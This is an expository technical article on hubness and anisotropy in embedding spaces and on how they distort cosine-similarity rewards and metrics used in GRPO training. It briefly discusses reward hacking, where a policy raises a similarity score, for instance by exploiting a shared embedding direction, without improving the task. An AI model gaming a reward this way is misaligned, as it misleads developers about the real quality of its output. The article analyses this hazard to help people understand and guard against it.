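# Hubness and anisotropy in embedding spaces as hazards for similarity-based rewards

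## Rewards and scores that measure similarity to examples

A similarity reward is a training signal based on how close a model's output is to an example of good output. A program converts both into lists of numbers, treats each list as a point in a space of many dimensions, and measures how close the two points are. Researchers use the same calculation to evaluate translations, image captions and generated pictures. Both uses assume that nearby points represent similar content, but two known problems can make this assumption unreliable. Some points, called hubs, are near neighbours of far more points than average, and the points as a whole often spread unevenly over the available directions, which is called anisotropy. These problems distort evaluation scores, and when the score is used as a reward they can also change the model itself, because training favours whatever raises the score.

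### Embeddings and closeness

An encoder is a neural network that turns an item, such as a text, an image or a recording, into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the item's embedding. CLIP, a widely used example, has one encoder for images and one for text. According to *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), CLIP's developers gathered 400 million images with captions from the web and trained the two encoders to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. In the version used in that paper, both encoders put out 512 numbers, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" become two points in the same 512-dimensional space. Sentence encoders often learn similarly, from pairs of translations or paraphrases. This training acts on similarities between whole vectors, so an individual coordinate need not mean anything.

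The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line length $\|u-v\|$. For vectors that already have length one, the two carry the same information about a pair:

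$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos(u,v)$$

For unit vectors, a higher cosine always means a shorter Euclidean distance, so the two measures rank any list of pairs identically, and swapping one for the other cannot repair a bad ranking. Averaging squared distances also ranks outputs exactly as averaging cosines does, but averaging plain distances may give a different ranking.

### Forms of the score

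Write $e$ for the unit-length embedding of a model's output and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the unit-length embeddings of the references, the examples of wanted output.

The simplest score uses one reference per prompt:

$$S_{\text{one}}=e\cdot r$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, grade Tibetan translations and headlines this way. They set the reward to zero below a threshold and rescale the remaining range to run from 0 to 1. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, takes the reference from a stronger language model and raises the cosine to a power of at least one, which gives extra weight to the closest outputs. In speech synthesis, the reference is a recording of the target speaker, and a speaker-recognition network supplies the embeddings. The cosine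 between these embeddings is the entire reward in *Beyond Fixed Targets* (2026). The first reinforcement-learning stage in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) gives it a weight of 0.3 and transcription accuracy a weight of 0.7. The reference can also be a caption for an image. In an early case, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated agents learned most of the tasks attempted from CLIP's cosine between the rendered scene and a short description of the goal.

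With several references, a designer can average:

$$S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}e\cdot r_i=e\cdot\bar r,\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i$$

The second equality holds because the dot product is linear, and it means that the score depends on the references only through their average $\bar r$. Any given output therefore scores the same against two quite different reference sets if their averages are equal. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to reward a model for describing a film scene accurately. For each sentence of the description, it averages the cosines to the best-matching fraction of the video's frames, then averages over sentences.

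The alternative is to keep only the best match:

$$S_{\text{max}}=\max_i\, e\cdot r_i$$

Taking the maximum similarity gives full credit for closeness to any single example. Wang and colleagues also tried this, using the single best frame. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, apply a weighted version to social-media posts. They compare a generated post with every past post in their collection, multiply each cosine similarity by a measure of how well the past post did, and keep the largest product. They chose the maximum rather than a weighted average so that a strong resemblance to one highly successful post would dominate.

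A fourth form subtracts closeness to unwanted examples. With a group $P$ of wanted captions and a group $N$ of unwanted ones,

$$S_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}e\cdot p-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}e\cdot n$$

For image editing, *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) uses one caption in each group, subtracting the image's cosine to the caption of the original from its cosine to the caption of the desired picture. This helps when an edited image could score well on the target caption while still looking much like the source. *VLM-RL* (2024) pairs a description of good driving with a description of bad driving, on the grounds that a purely negative goal teaches little besides avoidance. The subtracted term can also be a background level. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues reward a model's explanation of an exam answer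 for its cosine to a tutor's explanation, minus its cosine to the average embedding of a sample from their data. They needed the subtraction because cosines among explanations were generally high.

The last form discards the size of the cosines and keeps only their order. Put the references in a pool with other items, find the $k$ items in the pool nearest to the output, and count the references among them:

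$$S_{\text{nn}}=\#\{\,i: r_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest items to } e\,\}$$

*Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) evaluates captions with the single-target version. A generated caption succeeds if its own image is among the $k$ nearest images in CLIP's space, and the score is the share of captions that succeed. Unlike the previous formulas, this score depends on which other images are in the pool.

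A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice matters. The references are $r_1=(1,0)$ and $r_2=(0,1)$, the unwanted example is $n=(0.28,0.96)$, and the two outputs are $a=(0.96,0.28)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, all of length one. Output $a$ is nearly identical to $r_1$, while $b$ lies between the two references and fairly close to $n$. The squared distance from $a$ to $r_1$ is $0.04^2+0.28^2=0.08$, which matches $2-2\times0.96$.

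| Score | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to r₁ alone | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mean over r₁ and r₂ | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Maximum over r₁ and r₂ | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Mean over r₁ and r₂, minus cosine to n | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| References among the one nearest item in {r₁, r₂, n} | 1 | 0 |

Only the mean ranks $b$ highest. The output that maximizes the mean is the diagonal $(0.71,0.71)$, which scores 0.71 and resembles neither reference especially well, while a perfect copy of $r_1$ scores 0.50.

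### BERTScore, COMET and CLIPScore

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is a common metric in work on generated text and captions. It compares two texts by matching each token (a word or piece of a word) to the token in the other text with the highest cosine similarity. It then averages the matches in each direction to get precision and recall, and combines these into an F1 score.

CLIPScore needs no reference caption. Hessel and colleagues compute it as $2.5\times\max(\cos,0)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the embeddings of a caption and its image. They multiply by 2.5 because the cosines they observed ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4. A companion metric, RefCLIPScore, also uses the caption's highest cosine with any of a set of human-written captions.

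Evidence about cosine scores applies only partly to COMET, a machine translation metric built by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), because its standard score is not a pure distance. COMET encodes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference, then passes the embeddings, together with their products and differences, to a small output network trained to predict human quality ratings. That network can weight some directions heavily and ignore others. One variant from 2020, a ranking model, did compute its score from Euclidean distances.

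### Training on a similarity score

The model in training is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The encoder usually stays frozen throughout. Many recent projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and each output receives an advantage:

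$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes outputs that score above their group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. It also penalizes the policy for moving far from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The group can be small. Pappone and colleagues sample six outputs per prompt, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues sample eight.

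Because of this normalisation, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the advantages. A group with cosines of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produces the same advantages as one with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A narrow range of scores therefore does not by itself stop learning, but differences in the second decimal place affect the update as much as larger ones would, whether or not they are meaningful. The spread does matter in the setup that *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes for a speech model, which subtracts the mean but skips the division. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out that a group gives no signal if all its rewards are equal. A threshold of the kind Zhang, Liu and colleagues use can make the similarity part of the reward equal across a group, when every output falls below it.

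Some researchers think that comparing outputs within a group offers some protection against encoder errors. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports that an image generator improved at counting and attribute binding after training with CLIP as the reward, even though CLIP is poor at both. The proposed explanation is that GRPO only needs the encoder to rank the images in a group correctly, even if it misjudges how good each one is. CLIP did give the higher score to the matching number in a check on counting prompts, but the check used only ten prompts. The argument also covers only errors that all the outputs in a group share. An error that raises one output's score relative to the rest of its group still increases that output's advantage.

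### Why people use these rewards

Much of the appeal of similarity rewards is that they take less compute than the usual alternative for open-ended text, a large language model that judges every sampled output. Pappone and colleagues replaced the judge with a 600-million-parameter encoder and describe the saving as orders of magnitude. Similarity rewards are also dense, meaning that nearly every output gets a graded score. Plashchinsky compared a similarity reward with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else on five small language tasks. Over 100,000 training episodes, the all-or-nothing reward stayed near zero because the small models almost never produced the exact answer, while the similarity reward rose on all five tasks. Nobody has to label the policy's outputs, but a person or a stronger model still has to supply the references.

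Because of these advantages, the method spread to many fields in 2025 and 2026. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) rewards stories for resembling an author's prose. In driving, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes rewards of its type as usually based on the cosine similarity between a camera image and a written goal. In image generation, *ReCAST* (2026) trains on CLIP's image–text cosine similarity, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) combines similarity to a reference image with task-specific rules. Learned metrics also serve as rewards. The translation system in *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) trains on XCOMET-XXL, a large model related to COMET, alongside a language-model judge.

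Developers already expect such scores to invite reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) devotes a section to countermeasures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a check on the script each output was written in, because their multilingual encoder might otherwise reward text that mixed Tibetan with other languages. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers can score well without meeting the task's requirements.

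Results are mixed. External language-model judges preferred the explanations from Pappone and colleagues' similarity-trained model to those from versions trained on word overlap or on a judge's scores. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with BERTScore as the reward, and GPT-4's average grade for its answers fell from 3.21 to 2.47 out of 5. Both experiments compared kinds of reward, so neither shows whether the geometry of the embedding space caused the results. They also leave open when closeness between vectors stops indicating similar content, and what a policy learns to produce once that happens.

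## Why some points are near neighbours of too many others

Hubs turn up in ordinary collections of songs, images and texts, without anyone building them on purpose.

### Counting neighbours

Take a dataset of $n$ points and list the $k$ nearest neighbours of each one. The k-occurrence of a point $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of these lists that include $x$. A hub is a point with a k-occurrence far above average, and an antihub is a point that appears in no list at all. Hubness is the resulting skew, with a few hubs and many antihubs. Each of the $n$ lists has $k$ places, so

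$$\sum_x N_k(x)=kn$$

and the average k-occurrence is exactly $k$ in every dataset. Every extra list that includes a hub leaves one place fewer for the other points.

A small example in the plane has one point at the origin and four outer points at $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$. With $k=1$, the centre is the nearest neighbour of all four outer points, because it is at distance 1 from each of them and they are at least $\sqrt2$ apart. The centre is equally close to all four, so its own nearest neighbour is an arbitrary choice among them, and the k-occurrences are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0. In $d$ dimensions, the same construction has $2d$ outer points, so in 1,000 dimensions the central point can be the nearest neighbour of 2,000 others.

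The standard measure of hubness is the skewness of the k-occurrences, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation:

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\left(\frac{N_k(x)-k}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and about 1.3 for the five points above. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, treat a value of 3 as already high. Because of the cube, a few enormous hubs can dominate the result. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, therefore also use the Robin Hood score:

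$$H^k=\frac{\sum_x|N_k(x)-k|}{2k(n-1)}$$

In a large dataset, the Robin Hood score is the share of places in the nearest-neighbour lists that would have to go to different points for all k-occurrences to be equal. It can fall even as the skewness rises. One correction that Nielsen and Hansen tried had this effect because it evened out the k-occurrences across most of a dataset but left several very large hubs.

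### From songs to random numbers

The word "hub" comes from music retrieval. In *Improving Timbre Similarity*, Aucouturier and Pachet (2004) compared 350 songs by timbre, the overall character of their sound. They tried many variants of their method, but precision levelled off at about 65%, and the remaining errors were often serious. The ten nearest neighbours of Jimi Hendrix's "I Don't Live Today" were mostly similar rock songs, but included a calm acoustic folk song by Joni Mitchell. The Mitchell song was among the ten nearest neighbours of 57 songs, compared with an average of 10. Aucouturier and Pachet suspected that such songs, less than a tenth of the collection, caused most of the errors.

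Hubs also appeared in a much larger collection, so the small one was not to blame. In *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives*, Aucouturier and Pachet (2008) repeated the count on 15,460 songs with lists of 100 neighbours. One song by the French band Noir Désir appeared in 4,090 lists, more than a quarter of the total. The Mitchell song appeared in 21% of the lists, up from 16% in the small collection, even though each list now covered a much smaller fraction of the songs. Every type of model they tried produced hubs, though not always the same ones. They compared hubs to the "wolves" of speaker verification, people who are unusually good at passing for other speakers.

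A high count can reflect real similarity. Aucouturier and Pachet give the example of "A Hard Day's Night", which may really resemble a lot of 1960s pop, and they reserve the word "hub" for songs whose frequent matches are mostly false. Most later work defines hubs by the count alone, regardless of whether the matches are correct.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that the effect occurs even in random data. They generated 10,000 points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbours. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. The counts were skewed in the same direction for nearly all of the 50 real datasets they examined, though usually less strongly.

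### Why central points become hubs

Random data of this kind, called Gaussian, can be worked through by hand. As before, the squared distance between two points $x$ and $y$ is $\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$. In many dimensions, two independent random vectors are almost at right angles, so the last term is small compared with the other two and the squared distance is roughly $\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2$. When candidates $x$ are ranked by their distance to $y$, the term $\|y\|^2$ is the same for all of them, so the ranking depends only on $\|x\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$. The first term does not depend on $y$, so a candidate close to the centre has the same advantage in every point's list of neighbours.

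With $d=1000$, the squared norm $\|x\|^2$ averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}\approx45$. A point two standard deviations below this mean has a squared norm of about 911, so its squared distance to any other point is on average 89 less than a typical point's. The $2\,x\cdot y$ term in the squared distance varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt d\approx63$. The reduction of 89 is larger than this variation, and it applies to the point's distance to every other point in the dataset.

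89 is small compared with the average squared distance of about 2,000. But a point is among the five nearest of 10,000 only if its distance is in the extreme tail, where a small constant shift greatly changes the odds. An approximate calculation for 10,000 points and $k=5$ gives the following.

| Position of the point | Squared norm | Expected k-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations outside | 1,089 | 0.002 |
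| Average | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Two standard deviations inside | 911 | 47 |
| Three standard deviations inside | 866 | 280 |

Points still appear in an average of 5 neighbour lists, but a point at the average distance from the centre appears in fewer than one, and roughly half of all points are antihubs. This happens even though the points lie in a very thin shell, with norms that average about 31.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.7.

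The ratio of head start to noise, 89 to 63, is the same in any number of dimensions, so it cannot explain why the skewness grows. However, close candidates become scarcer as the number of dimensions increases. In 3 dimensions, 10,000 points are dense enough that most points have several others very near them. For those neighbours, the term $2\,x\cdot y$ almost cancels both squared norms, so a head start hardly matters. In 1,000 dimensions, no two points are that close. The cosine between two independent vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the best-aligned of 10,000 candidates reaches only about 0.12. The five nearest neighbours of a typical point are only about 6% closer to it than the average point is.

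This bunching of distances around a common value is called distance concentration. Nielsen and colleagues point out that it also means a little noise in the vectors can change which points are nearest.

### Dimension or density

Researchers describe the cause of hubness differently. Radovanović and colleagues call it an inherent property of high-dimensional data under widely used assumptions. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, prefer an explanation that Low and colleagues proposed in 2013, which attributes hubness to uneven density. Where density varies, a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, so points in the densest regions appear in more nearest-neighbour lists. A boundary has the same effect, because a point near it can only have neighbours further in. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is near a boundary. If points fill a cube of side 1 evenly,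 19% lie within 0.05 of a face in two dimensions and 99.997% in 100 dimensions.

High dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs. When points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, the density is constant, the surface has no edge and no point is more central than another, however high the dimension. Salvy and colleagues generated 20,000 such points in 32 dimensions and found no hubs, whereas Gaussian data of the same size and dimension had many, all near the centre. Nielsen and Hansen scaled every vector in Gaussian data to length one, which spreads the points evenly over a sphere. In the highest-dimensional case they show, this reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 and the Robin Hood score from 0.61 to 0.12.

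Uneven density is not sufficient either. Gaussian data in 3 dimensions is much denser at the centre than at the edges, yet its skewness is only 0.12. Newman and Rinott's 1985 theorem, which Radovanović and colleagues discuss, covers both conditions for points with independent, identically distributed coordinates. Let $\beta$ be the correlation between a random point's squared distances to two other random points. If $\beta$ is zero, a point that is close to one point is no more likely to be close to another, and the counts for $k=1$ approach what chance would produce. If $\beta$ is positive, points in some positions tend to be closer to the other points in general. As the dimension and then the number of points go to infinity, the count for a typical point goes to zero while the variance of the counts goes to infinity, so nearly every point is an antihub and a handful of points fill nearly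 all the lists.

For Gaussian data, $\beta$ equals 1/4 in every dimension, so the positional advantage is present in all of them. Reversing the order of the limits, so that there are many points relative to the number of dimensions, removes the hubs. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about emphasis, since uneven density gives some positions an advantage and high dimensionality makes that advantage determine the ranking.

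### Why unit length does not solve it

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but this doesn't make cosine-based rewards safe, because real embeddings point unevenly in different directions. The result for the sphere applies when the directions are even. Once embeddings are scaled to length one, a point's average cosine to a dataset depends on the dataset only through its mean, as it did with several references. If that mean is not zero, a point that lines up with it is closer than usual to the dataset as a whole, much as a Gaussian point with a small norm is.

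The same can happen inside a cluster of similar items. Radovanović and colleagues clustered each of their datasets and found that hubs usually lie near the centre of their own cluster. In a dataset of spoken letters, a point's k-occurrence had a correlation of −0.31 with its distance from the overall mean and −0.76 with its distance from the nearest cluster mean.

Salvy and colleagues measured how much scaling embeddings to length one reduces hubness with real encoders. Averaged over their combinations of encoder and dataset, scaling cut the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%, and cut the rate at which the top 1% of points appear in neighbour lists from 8.8 to 6.0 times that of the average point. Without hubness, they would expect less than 1% antihubs and a ratio slightly above 2. A cosine score, which includes this scaling, therefore reduces hubness but does not eliminate it.

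### Why shorter vectors and more data do not help much

The intrinsic dimension of an embedding predicts hubness better than its number of coordinates does. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the smallest number of coordinates that would reproduce the distances between the points, so it is much lower than the actual number when many coordinates vary together. Across the 50 datasets of Radovanović and colleagues, the rank correlation of skewness with intrinsic dimension was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the number of coordinates.

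They also tested this more directly by shuffling the values within each coordinate separately. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependencies between coordinates, which raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of coordinates. The spoken-letter data has 617 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14, and shuffling raised its skewness from 1.1 to 6.5. Skewness also rose in most of the other high-dimensional datasets.

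Reducing the number of dimensions is therefore unlikely to reduce hubness without losing information. Radovanović and colleagues reduced several datasets with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance and drops the rest. Skewness stayed about constant until only a small percentage of the coordinates remained, then fell suddenly. They interpret the drop as the point where the reduction reaches the data's intrinsic dimension, below which it can discard real information.

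Adding more samples from the same distribution leaves the same dense and sparse regions. In principle, enough points would remove the hubs, because every point would eventually have others very close to it, but the number needed is impractically large. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about $2^d$ times as many points, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. For an intrinsic dimension of 20, that is about a million times as many.

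The evidence on whether training an encoder on more data reduces hubness is mixed. Nielsen and Hansen tested four widely available sentence encoders trained on far more data than their own models. All four had low skewness on questions from Yahoo Answers, which were in their training data, and high skewness on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts that was not. Training on a particular kind of text may therefore reduce hubness for that text. But skewness was also low on the news articles of AG News, where Nielsen and Hansen's own models mostly scored low too, so the nature of the dataset also matters.

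### How much hubness current encoders show

Salvy and colleagues provide the most recent broad measurements for images and audio. The table gives the range over four image datasets for each image encoder, and a single figure for the audio encoder CLAP on a music archive. All the figures use lists of five neighbours and were measured before any scaling of the embeddings to length one.

| Encoder | Coordinates | Top 1% of points, relative to average | Antihubs |
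|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

Hubness can be worse in a newer encoder. DINOv3 has a higher top-1% figure and a larger share of antihubs than its predecessor, DINOv2, on every dataset. Its vectors are also four times as long, but the two encoders differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that length is the reason.

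For text, the choice of dataset seems to matter more than the choice of encoder. The four pretrained encoders that Nielsen and Hansen tested had skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, but only about 2 on both AG News and Yahoo Answers. Duplicates may account for some of the skewness on 20 Newsgroups, which includes 268 texts that are empty or contain only spaces. Ten of these had k-occurrences above 100, and 252 had a k-occurrence of zero. Nielsen and Hansen used lists of ten nearest neighbours, so probably the empty texts have identical embeddings and the software, breaking ties the same way each time, put the same ten in every empty text's list. That would raise the skewness without bringing any two different texts closer together.

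Other measurements on text show milder hubness. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, embedded 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances. With lists of eight neighbours, the skewness was about 1.1 for OpenAI's ada-002 and for GTE, an encoder from Alibaba, and 2.0 for BGE, another popular encoder, compared with 0.4 for their random baseline. These values probably understate the skewness in a large collection, because a set of 150 points leaves little room for large hubs. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examined embeddings of words in context and called the neighbourhood structure "selective but non-pathological".

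### What hubs and antihubs do to retrieval

In a search system, a hub appears among the results for many unrelated queries, and an antihub rarely appears at all. With DINOv3, between a fifth and a quarter of the images in each dataset are not among the five nearest neighbours of any other image. Being a near neighbour is also not always mutual. If a text is among the ten nearest neighbours of a hundred others, at least ninety of those cannot be among its own ten.

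Hubness can concentrate bad matches on the hubs without increasing the total number of bad matches. Radovanović and colleagues used labelled data and counted a match as bad when the two points had different labels. Across their datasets, the share of bad matches had almost no correlation with skewness (−0.08) but a strong correlation with how often points with different labels fell into the same cluster (0.85). At high intrinsic dimension, more of the bad matches fell on the hubs. In nearest-neighbour classification, where each neighbour votes for its own label, giving less weight to the points with the most bad matches improved accuracy on the six datasets they present.

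Experiments that reduce hubness give some idea of how much harm it does. Nielsen and Hansen also classified texts by their nearest neighbours, and corrected for hubness by rescaling the vectors and then the distances. On 20 Newsgroups, the error rate of the four pretrained encoders fell by 7 to 9%, for example from 29.5% to 27.2%. It barely changed on the two datasets with low skewness. They caution that their correction also reduces the influence of a few coordinates with unusually high variance, so lower hubness may not account for the whole improvement. In image–text and video–text search, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also reports lower skewness and better retrieval.

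Some hubs are harmless, including the extreme ones in language models' next-token predictions. To predict the next token, a model compares a vector for the preceding text with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens as each text's neighbours and found skewness above 40 in all five models they tested. In every model, at least one token was a neighbour of more than 10,000 of the 50,000 texts. But these hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are likely continuations of many texts. On one dataset, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. When the researchers compared the models' internal vectors by ordinary distance, as a similarity score does, they generally found hubs with no such justification.

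High skewness is therefore a reason to look at the hubs, but it does not by itself prove harm. If a reward counts how many references are among an output's nearest neighbours, a hub reference can raise the reward for outputs that do not resemble it, while an antihub reference will seldom raise the reward for any output, however good an example the reference is.

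## Embeddings that share a direction or use few dimensions

Anisotropy means that a set of embeddings uses some directions much more than others, whereas hubness concerns individual points that have too many neighbours. Researchers use "anisotropy" for three defects. The embeddings can have a large average vector, so that they all point partly the same way. A few directions can hold most of the variance, which is the spread around that average. Some dimensions can also collapse, so that the embeddings barely vary along them. These defects often occur together, but they distort a similarity score in different ways, and a measure of one can miss the others.

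### How to measure the three defects

The usual measure of a shared direction is the mean cosine between randomly chosen embeddings. It is close to 1 when the embeddings occupy a narrow cone and about 0 when they point evenly in all directions. For unit-length embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_n$ with average $\bar u$,

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_i\cdot u_j=\bar u\cdot\bar u=\|\bar u\|^2$$

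so in a large set the mean cosine is the squared length of the average vector. A mean cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an average vector of length 0.84. A mean of 0 does not prove that the embeddings are evenly spread, however. If half of them pointed one way and half the opposite way, the mean would be 0 even though they used only one direction.

Detecting dominant directions requires variances, which do not depend on the average vector. Principal component analysis finds a set of perpendicular directions and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each, so the top direction's share of the variance is $\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$. A simpler measure is the share of variance in the single coordinate that varies most. It depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the whole set can spread one large coordinate over many, even though it leaves every cosine unchanged.

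The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the embeddings effectively use:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $k$. With 100 directions of variance 1 and one of variance 100, the variances add up to 200 and their squares to 10,100, so the ratio is 40,000/10,100, or about 4. Adding the one dominant direction lowers the effective dimension from 100 to about 4, although the other directions haven't changed.

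Four directions of variance 50 and 97 of variance zero also give a participation ratio of 4, but here the other dimensions really have collapsed. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the list of variances as well as the ratio. Removing the largest variance from each list changes the ratio to 100 for the first and 3 for the second.

Another popular measure, IsoScore, runs from 0, when all the variance lies in one direction, to 1, when every direction has the same variance. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, give the formula for $d$ dimensions as

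$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{\left(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\right)^2-d}{d(d-1)}$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the variances are from being equal. Written in terms of the variances, the expression inside the large brackets equals $\sqrt{d\cdot\text{PR}}$, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{\text{PR}-1}{d-1}$$

IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale, and it has the same ambiguity. IsoScore is 0.03 in the example with one dominant direction.

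Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 text encoders in all these ways. Seven of them show how differently the defects can combine. The first four are language models not trained specifically for similarity, and the last three are embedders, which are fine-tuned to produce embeddings for comparison.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the top coordinate | Participation ratio |
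|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% | about 2 of 768 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% | about 23 of 768 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% | about 16 of 4,096 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.5% | about 53 of 768 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | about 122 of 1,024 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% | about 128 of 1,024 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.019 | 0.4% | about 151 of 384 |

GPT-2 and E5-large both have a strong shared direction, but only GPT-2 has a dominant coordinate. Mistral-7B has a lower mean cosine than E5-large but effectively uses far fewer dimensions.

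An experiment by Meyer and Buys confirms that the defects can change separately. They continued training nine language models on African languages and added a penalty for one defect at a time. Penalising the mean cosine lowered it by 0.18 to 0.69, while IsoScore changed by at most 0.011. Penalising a low IsoScore raised IsoScore in every model and kept the mean cosine within about 0.06 of its value after ordinary training.

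### What each defect does to a score

A shared direction makes unrelated items look alike. Suppose every unit-length embedding consists of the same shared part, with squared length 0.7, and an individual part at right angles to it, with squared length 0.3. If $c$ is the cosine between two individual parts, the cosine between the whole embeddings is

$$0.7+0.3\,c$$

Two items with nothing in common ($c=0$) then score 0.70, and two very similar ones ($c=0.8$) score 0.94. A designer who sets the reward to zero below 0.6 would exclude almost nothing. But the order of the pairs doesn't change, and GRPO's normalisation would remove the effect entirely because it cancels constants and scale. In real embeddings, the individual parts differ in length, so some outputs lie closer to the shared direction than others and score higher against almost any reference. A policy can exploit this difference.

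Dominant directions can change how outputs are ranked. Suppose the first of three coordinates depends on punctuation and varies widely, while the other two depend on meaning. The reference is $(3,1,0)$. An output at $(3,0,1)$ has the same punctuation but an unrelated meaning, and an output at $(0,1,0)$ has the right meaning but different punctuation. Their cosines with the reference are 0.90 and 0.32, so the output with the wrong meaning scores much higher. Without the first coordinate, the cosines would be 0 and 1.

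Collapsed dimensions make different answers score the same. If an encoder's output did not vary with the dose in a medical answer, "5 mg" and "50 mg" would have identical embeddings and receive identical rewards under any formula applied to those embeddings. Training would then not teach the policy to get the dose right. Rescaling may recover the difference if the variance along a dimension is tiny, but if it is zero, only a different encoder or an additional check can help.

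### From word vectors to rogue dimensions

Research on these defects in text began with word vectors, which assign one fixed embedding to each word. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every set they tested, including word2vec and GloVe, shared a direction. The average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. After they subtracted this average, about 10 of the 300 directions still had far more variance than the others. A word's position along the two directions with the most variance depended heavily on how common the word was, so cosine similarity partly reflected word frequency.

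Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average embedding and then removed the two or three directions with the most variance, whereas noise removal usually drops those with the least. This improved agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity by 4% on average over 21 datasets. For single words, however, GloVe's results got worse on one of seven similarity tests.

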